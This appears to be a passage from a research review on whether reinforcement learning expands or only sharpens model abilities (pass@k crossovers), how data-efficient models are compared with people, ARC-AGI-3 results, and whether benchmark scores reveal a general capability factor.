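A difference of one or two percentage points at large *k* can easily be chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that separate error bars along a pass@k curve can't show whether such a difference is real, because neighbouring points reuse the same attempts and rise and fall together. Yang compared models problem by problem and accepted a crossover only given clear evidence of both a gain at small *k* and a loss at larger *k*.

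Of nine public RLVR models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. All four appeared to cross between 25 and 74 attempts, but the evidence was too weak for three of them. The models that failed the standard may still cross. In one typical comparison, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting the small loss that the data suggested.

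The length limit can also decide the result. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so a tight limit can make the base model look less able than it is. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts and the trained model on 12%, and there was no crossover. At 16,000 tokens, a crossover was visible but not statistically clear. At 32,000 tokens, where the base model ran out of space on only 6% of attempts, the crossover was statistically clear. A tight limit can also disadvantage RLVR models, which fell below their base model at every number of attempts on programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

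Yang's best test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, a limit of 32,768 tokens and 128 attempts per problem.

| Model | pass@1, before → after | Change in pass@128 | Problems only the base model solved | Problems only the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
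| AceReason-7B | 74% → 80% | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

The two smaller models had clear crossovers, which began somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but the two larger ones did not. The larger models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, so this is only weak evidence that size matters. Each of the four trained models solved some problems that its base model had missed and missed some that it had solved. Luck explains part of both counts, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in the next 128.

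By this standard, Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) has weak evidence for the blunt conclusion that RL "sharpens" and "does not expand". Training Qwen3-14B raised its pass@1 on 30 mathematics problems by 2.1 percentage points, but the number solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. The ten problems that the base model could not solve stayed unsolved. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result but warns against treating it as a general law. The training run may also have been a poor example, because on a separate test that involves long reasoning, the trained model scored 22%, down from 46% before training. Another version, in which training adjusted only a small add-on to the network, kept its score.

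### What happened to the lost problems

Yang found that sharpening raises a model's success rate on some hard problems and lowers it on others. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The pattern was the same when the attempts were split into two halves, so it was not luck.

ProRL did worse than the base model on some hard problems and better on others. Of the 27 problems that the base model had solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44%, but its typical success rate on the rest was seven times the base model's. The whole crossover came from the 33 lost problems, about 3% of the test, and disappeared when Yang removed them.

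This is a difficulty for Zhou's account, in which the effect of training on a problem depends on whether the base model's success rate on it is above or below a threshold. Training may be more likely to lose a rare solution, but problems that start with the same success rate can end up at opposite extremes. Yang suggests that the base model's wrong answers also matter. If most of them are the same, training can strengthen that wrong answer along with everything else the model already favours.

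The failed attempts fit this explanation. On the lost problems, which the base model had occasionally solved, the trained models nearly always finished normally, and more than half of their answers were the same wrong one. Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution written by the base model. With the first 128 tokens, it never solved the problem, and with 4,096 tokens, often nearly the whole solution, it succeeded on only 17% of attempts. On one geometry problem, the trained model found the key step but then abandoned it and returned to the simpler wrong answer.

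In a more controlled experiment, Yang trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, which is within the margin of error, although one version showed a statistically clear loss at fewer attempts. The losses were small compared with the gain on single attempts, which was about 23 percentage points for that version.

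### Evidence that training can add ability

Yang also trained a version of the model to imitate written solutions instead of learning by trial and error. It gained only about 12 percentage points on single attempts, but it stayed ahead of the base model up to 4,096 attempts, where it had solved 24 more problems. Yue and colleagues had found a larger effect with a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every value of *k*. These results suggest that, to add ability, training needs solutions that the model would rarely or never find for itself.

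Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with training on a teacher model's solutions. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They then trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems that were hard but not all out of reach, so that enough groups of attempts would contain a correct answer. They repeated this cycle three times with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

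Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 500 problems of MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the number of cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a problem fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed 38 that they had solved before.

This is good evidence that training that includes RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the training also used the teacher's solutions. The base scores are also surprisingly low for a model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on its first attempts at AIME 2024 and solved only 17% of the problems within 256 attempts. A low limit on answer length could cause this, in which case some of the improvement might come from learning to finish within the limit.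 Yang's experiments with DeepScaleR show how large such an effect can be.

The best-known claim that RLVR can expand ability without a teacher comes from ProRL, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that much longer training on a wider range of tasks lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. Yang's results count against this for competition mathematics, where ProRL-1.5B solved 22 fewer problems than its base model in 128 attempts. But ProRL-1.5B solved 11 problems that the base model had missed, and Yang found no crossover between the two on programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens. It is still unclear whether long and varied training expands ability on other kinds of task.

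### What success at large *k* means

A model can reach a correct final answer through an incorrect solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the answer to about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess blindly, but when *k* is large, even occasional guesses could make a base model look more capable than it is. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and it can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.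 But the AIME check covers very few problems, and a few problems can be enough to cause a crossover.

There is also no sharp line between a rare solution and an impossible one. With enough attempts, even a program that picked words at random would write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raised a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, a strict defender of sharpening could say that the model could already produce the solution, but for its users the ability would be new. Pass@256 would also count it as new, since it would rise from almost zero to almost 100%. The low and falling values of pass@256 therefore show that RLVR seldom did this in these experiments, not that it never can.

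A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. In mathematics and programming, software can often identify it. For a business plan or a medical opinion, a person would have to read all 256 answers, and would probably prefer the trained model even if it could no longer find a few rare solutions.

Long tasks make the distinction even harder to draw, because greater reliability on the steps can become a new ability on the whole. Suppose a task consists of ten problems like the easier ones in the first example, and the model learns only at the end whether it got all ten right. With a 0.3 chance of solving each problem before training, it completes the task about six times in a million attempts. With a 0.7 chance after training, it completes the task almost 3% of the time. Pass@256 on the full task would rise from 0.15% to 99.9%, although pass@256 on each single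 problem was already close to 100% before training. Tests on single questions could therefore show pure sharpening even when the same training made long tasks possible for the first time.

### What carries over to the leading models

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of the problems were in mathematics or programming and needed a single answer. Yang's own GRPO runs lasted 100 steps, while DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as long. Yang lists tasks with tools and many rounds of action as an open question. The leading models have improved most visibly on those tasks, where better individual steps are also most likely to add up to new abilities.

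Developers of the leading models don't usually release the versions from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. Comparing successive releases, as in the Toolathlon results, doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because pretraining and teacher data may also have changed. The experiments on small models therefore can't show that the leading models are limited to what their base models could already do.

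One finding should carry over more easily to larger models. An algorithm that learns only by comparing successes with failures learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, whatever the model's size. A larger model will fail completely on fewer problems, but its developer will still need easier versions, partial credit, worked solutions, many more attempts or something similar for the rest. If the leading companies use such methods, their reinforcement learning could expand what a model can do, which the plain RLVR in most of these experiments did not.

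## How much data models need to learn

Worked solutions, easier problems and extra attempts can all help a model learn something new, but the developer has to supply them. If a new model scores higher only because its developer supplied more of them, it may be no better at learning than the old one. Comparing the two models' sample efficiency, or how little data and practice each needs, would show whether the new one learns better. The term can refer to learning at different stages of a model's development and use.

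In pretraining, the question is how much text a model must read before it predicts new text well. In later training, it is how many tasks, attempts and expert examples the model needs to acquire a skill, such as building a financial spreadsheet. After training, when the model's weights no longer change, it is how many examples or moves the model needs to work out something new within a single prompt or session. A model can improve to need less data in one of these cases but not in the others.

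### Patel's argument that better data explains the gains

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from it. In his view, even reinforcement learning is a way to make data. The developer has the model make many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to imitate them. This works only if the model sometimes finds a correct solution, so developers also buy demonstrations from human experts.

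These demonstrations are very specific. Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. Patel thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this work to old expert systems, in which specialists wrote their reasoning directly into a program.

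Patel also cites a finding by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a leading model's public answers but can't copy its training methods in the same way, so he infers that data matters more. This is weak evidence, because methods as well as data could spread through staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering, which he suggested in his December essay as reasons the leading companies stay close together.

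The large market for expert data shows that current models need a lot of it, but it doesn't show that they need as much for each skill as older models did. Testing that would require training an old and a new model on the same practice tasks and counting how many each needed to reach the same level, and Patel cites no such comparison.

Patel accepts that inefficient learners can still be very useful, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This works less well for skills needed in only one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training process for every small task like this would cost more than it was worth, whereas a new employee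 would learn it on the job.

### Comparing a model's reading with a person's

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate gives 210 million words. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so this is nearer 280 million tokens, but the difference matters little here.

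Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models. Newman's estimate of tens of trillions supports the lower part of that range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as Patel's young adult has read, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold, which therefore fits only the top of his range.

One objection is that children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. If these experiences count, Patel puts a person's total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which reduces the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. He replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, so sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. But a blind or deaf person still has the other senses and can move around. Their intelligence shows that people can do without one major sense, but it doesn't show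 that they could learn as well from language alone.

A leading model also knows far more facts than any adult, so some of its extra reading went toward learning those additional facts. A fairer comparison would measure how much data each needed to learn the same skill.

Patel makes this comparison for driving, but the result depends heavily on what counts as experience. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so that would be roughly 100 million to a billion hours of driving. Newman's figure for Waymo was only millions of hours, about 10 to 100 times the teenager's waking hours. Patel may be counting Tesla's fleet or simulated driving.

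### Evolution, and why learning and robustness may be linked

Evolution may have given people a head start that models must make up for in pretraining. Patel doubts that evolution could have supplied much knowledge directly. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome's three billion letters actually fit in about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point. He thinks evolution more likely provided a good way of learning and good goals to learn from. Even if pretraining makes up for that head start, this would not explain why a model still needs so much practice for each new skill afterwards.

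Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives evolution more credit for how quickly people learn in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). Our ancestors relied on sight, hearing and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with much of what they need to learn these skills. Sutskever thinks that by the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Since people still learn them quickly and reliably, he suspects that people have a better general method of learning than AI models do.

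Sutskever considers it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. Developers may worsen the problem by designing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want models to score well on.

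Sutskever also links fast learning to robustness. A teenager learning to drive can tell right away how well it is going and correct mistakes without a teacher. In machine learning, a value function does this by estimating during a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows long before the game ends that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. He believes that people's value functions are extremely robust and help explain why people learn so quickly.

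If he is right, the same improvement could help models learn faster and make them more reliable, because a model that could tell when an attempt was going badly could learn from it and correct it sooner. But he supports this with analogies rather than experiments, and says he can't discuss his ideas about the underlying principle in detail. He also acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make matching people harder. One of his examples is a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Poor generalization could cause this, but so could losing track of earlier changes.

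### How much data larger models could save

Larger models learn more from the same data, so one way to close the gap might be to keep making models larger. Patel tests this idea with the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

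The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so with a fixed budget, a developer who wants 1% more parameters must use about 1% less data. The extra parameters reduce the size penalty by about α% of its value, while the missing data increases the data penalty by about β% of its value. At the best split between the two, known as the compute-optimal point, these changes cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

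The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data penalty. Unlimited parameters would remove the size penalty. The developer could then use less data until the data penalty alone was as large as the two penalties had been together. Cutting the data by a factor of *k* multiplies the data penalty by *k*^β, so:

*k* = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, *k* is about 8.5. This agrees with Patel's claim that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data for the same loss.

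The saving depends on how many training tokens per parameter the developer starts with. Chinchilla recommends about 20, but developers often use up to 2,000 because smaller models cost less to run. At 2,000, which is 100 times the recommended ratio, the same equation gives a saving of about 200 times. Patel's rough figures for a leading model, 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, are much closer to Chinchilla's recommendation, so his smaller factor is reasonable for the models he describes. Neither saving is close to 50,000 times. But if sensory experience counts and the true gap is only 100 to 10,000 times, a saving of 200 times would close much or all of it.

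### Experiments that get more from the same text

The Chinchilla law describes standard training, and other methods may need less data. Researchers have reason to look for them because the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train the best model from a fixed set of 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person's childhood.

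Standard methods soon stopped helping. Training models on the same text too many times made them fit it too closely and get worse at predicting new text. Adding parameters had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers corrected this with much stronger weight decay, which reduces memorising by pulling a model's parameters toward zero during training. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better, but according to the fitted curve, adding parameters could not bring the loss below 3.43.

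Training several models separately and averaging their predictions got past this limit. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated best for a single model of any size. With unlimited models of this size and better settings, the estimated loss fell to 3.27. This may be because each model learns to use different clues in the same text.

Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the estimated loss from combining larger models with averaging. Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. They also tested averaging on existing models given further training in mathematics. A group trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

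Others have since reported further gains. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a group of models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random words in the training text and had models predict the next word both with and without the gaps. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times the data.

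These experiments show that fairly simple changes can make pretraining several times more data-efficient. But the main results come from pretraining on only 100 million to 400 million tokens, and the figure of 5.17 is an estimate for unlimited computing power. Kim and colleagues also tested larger datasets and predict that the savings would persist with more data, but leading models train on vastly more than any of these experiments used. The changes also leave most of the gap between models and people. Lowering the loss from 3.43 to 3.27 raises the probability that a model typically gives the correct next token from about 3% to about 4%. The resulting models are still weak at language, while a person who has heard 200 million words speaks fluently. And the experiments don't settle what caused the recent gains, because they can't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has used such methods.

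Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla law fits poorly when models are trained repeatedly on limited data. According to the law, a shortage of data should worsen the performance of small and large models equally. In their experiments, it hurt large models more, so adding parameters helped less when data was scarce. Patel's factor of about ten may therefore be too favorable to standard training.

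Models can also learn a narrow skill from very little data without any pretraining on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network on about 1,000 visual puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle has its own rule, but Vakde notes that every concept needed for the test also appears in the training puzzles. A language model has to learn a far wider range of concepts.

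### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a model learns after training. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the player's input as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. The player isn't told what the objects are or what the goal is, and gets no hints about progress, so it has to experiment. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so that no one can memorise them.

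The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. To score 100%, a model has to finish every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from the spring. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The provider adapter is the harness that keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

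| Model | Date of results | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Models now tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. This is strong evidence against the view that models always need much more experience than people to learn something new. Sutskever gave his interview before these results, though his claim was also about how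 well skills carry over to other work.

The results provide little evidence about how much data a model needs during training. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that was built on an open model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. It learned each game by testing ideas about the rules and saving confirmed rules and reusable programs in files, without any training on the test games. But one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. Learning quickly within a game may therefore depend on a lot of earlier practice.

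The test has also drawn criticism for how much the harness affects the score. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off, so its memory affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that made the older GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% without any change to its weights.

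Part of this gain came from the researchers rerunning games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Their harness also supplied a method that the model must find for itself in the standard one. Even so, Sol clearly had more of the necessary ability than its low scores suggested. Sol and Astra may differ partly because Astra finds and follows such a method with less help. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra built its own maps, rule models and planning programs for each game.

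A score of 100% does not represent an average person, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

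### Practice that only the real world can provide

In a game, the player gets an immediate response to every move and can easily start again. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most valuable work isn't like this, and that better learning algorithms can't make up for missing experience. Even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't learn if no relevant data exists.

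Reed distinguishes records of a task from writing about it. Programmers leave a record of their work in code, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to do much of the work. The internet has mostly advice and commentary on negotiating an investment or running for office. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing data. A developer can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic without knowing how real negotiators behave. Some information, such as what customers will buy at a given price, doesn't exist until people make real choices. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software. He expects automatic grading to be even less reliable where success is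 harder to define.

A good enough learner could learn on the job, as people do, but Reed argues that developers would need a wide range of real problems to create and test one. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this argument somewhat, since models now learn games they haven't played before. They don't refute it, because a game provides in minutes the kind of feedback that a new business might take months to get.

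His claim that the relevant data is often zero also depends on how well a model generalizes. A person starting a new job has no experience in it, but can use what they learned at school, in other work and from dealing with people. The better a learner generalizes, the more of its past experience is relevant. So better generalization can reduce the need for practice in a particular job, even if it can't reveal facts that nobody has discovered.

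A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests another way around the problem. Even if a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, a company could run tens of thousands of copies in different workplaces and combine what they learn. Together, 10,000 copies would collect that much experience in a tenth of the time a person needs to learn the job. Patel expects the benefit to shrink as the copies' experiences start to overlap, so that the millionth AI consultant would probably learn little that the others hadn't. The commenter also accepts that pooling works only for jobs that many copies can do at once. Copies could not learn to win a war this way, for example, because no one could deploy a thousand of them in a thousand different wars.

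## Whether gains spread across unlike tasks

A learner that generalizes well gets better at many things by practising a few. If AI models learn this way, a model that improves at programming should also improve at law and biology, and its scores on unlike tests should rise together. Scores do rise together, but they would also do so if developers were improving many separate abilities at once, or if models were just making fewer mistakes in every kind of work.

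### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Psychologists find one in people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Researchers can use principal component analysis to look for one among AI models. The table gives invented scores for four models.

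| Model | Coding | Maths | Vision | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 20 | −29 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 60 | 29 |
| S | 80 | 60 | 80 | 41 |

The method looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The average on each benchmark is 50, and the best sum is:

first component = 0.61 × (coding − 50) + 0.56 × (maths − 50) + 0.56 × (vision − 50)

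This one number captures 82% of the variation in the table. Its weights are all positive and nearly equal, so it is close to a plain average and could naturally be called general ability. Of the weighted sums uncorrelated with this one, maths minus vision captures the most variation, another 13%.

But suppose P and Q came out in 2024 and R and S in 2026. Within each year, the model that is better at maths is worse at vision. The newer models beat the older ones on every benchmark, and that gap between generations produces all of the positive correlation in the table. Comparing only models from the same year would reveal no general factor.

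### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI applied this method to real scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component captured about half of the variation, and all of its weights were positive. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight at 0.30, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had 0.19. Epoch also ran the method on random data of the same shape. The first component from the real scores was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

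The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's focus on agents that write software.

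These benchmark scores would look much the same in either of two possible worlds that Epoch describes. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers pay to develop all of them because customers want them. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because training on specialised tasks might still help with others.

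The method may have made the first component look stronger. Most models have no scores on most tests, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on five similar cases. Such estimates can make a model's performance look more uniform than it is.

The correlation between pairs of benchmarks is a simpler measure that doesn't require filling gaps. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. The small difference suggests that a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in another fairly well. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The invented table has an extreme form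 of this problem.

### One scale for every model

The strong correlations led Epoch to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score even when models have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

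C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from all the scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. By the formula, Fable should score about 91% on WeirdML and Astra about 87%. Both should score above 99% on ARC-AGI, so their scores on that test would barely differ.

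In late 2026, Epoch switched the index to a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method estimates a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Astra, for example, is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch moved scores by only about one point on average. The method assumes that one number describes each model's ability, so a narrow range isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

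Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Epoch counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with an expected score of 99.99% is 44 points above it. The choice of cutoff should matter less in practice, because the full calculation allows for noise and uses many benchmarks, but it matters most for the strongest models.

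Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the index can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% only because of the shape of the curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis also found that replacing each model's ECI with its rank hardly changes the results, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern for judging whether gains spread, because people design and choose them to separate the current models. A kind of work that every model fails, or that nobody has turned into a test, doesn't affect the index.

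*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four. The researchers added scores for groups of humans and found that one scale could not fit them. Most people score nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles that are hard for models, but close to chance on graduate science questions that are easy for models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of such science questions, a skilled generalist scores 22%, a specialist 81% and the best model 95%.

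The four dimensions are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-dimension version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did. Models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge but still scored lower than experts on the puzzles. So the general factor among models isn't simply the ability that makes some people better than others at tests.

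The four dimensions are uncertain because only 6% of the table had scores in it. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis gave different dimensions. The researchers therefore made the analysis favour solutions in which each new model improves on the last one in its family, which partly assumes the broad improvement in question. The dimension for older tests may also reflect timing more than ability, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores from models released after mid-2024.

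### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Money alone could produce a general factor. Suppose a company has three teams collecting training data, one each for programming, law and vision, and no team's work helps the others. If the company doubles all three budgets every year, all three scores will rise, and an analyst who sees only the scores will find one strong factor. More computing power for pretraining has a similar effect, because it goes into a single model that is then scored on every test.

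Greater reliability would do the same. The next table assumes, for simplicity, that a task succeeds only if every step does. The three AI models in it have the same abilities and differ only in how often they make mistakes.

| Success rate per step | 10-step spreadsheet tasks | 30-step coding tasks | 100-step legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

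The scores rise together in three unlike fields, and principal component analysis would find that a single factor explains nearly all of the variation. That factor would be the error rate, but an analyst could easily mistake it for intelligence, especially since the legal score rises from 13% to 90%.

A general factor therefore shows that something improves scores across many fields, but not what. To find out more, researchers could train one copy of a model on extra programming tasks and another on extra legal tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each, then test both copies in both fields. By running each test many times, they could see whether any gain in the field a copy hadn't practiced came from solving tasks it couldn't solve before or from making fewer slips on tasks it could. If training improves a deep, general ability, each copy would gain nearly as much in the other's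 field as in its own.

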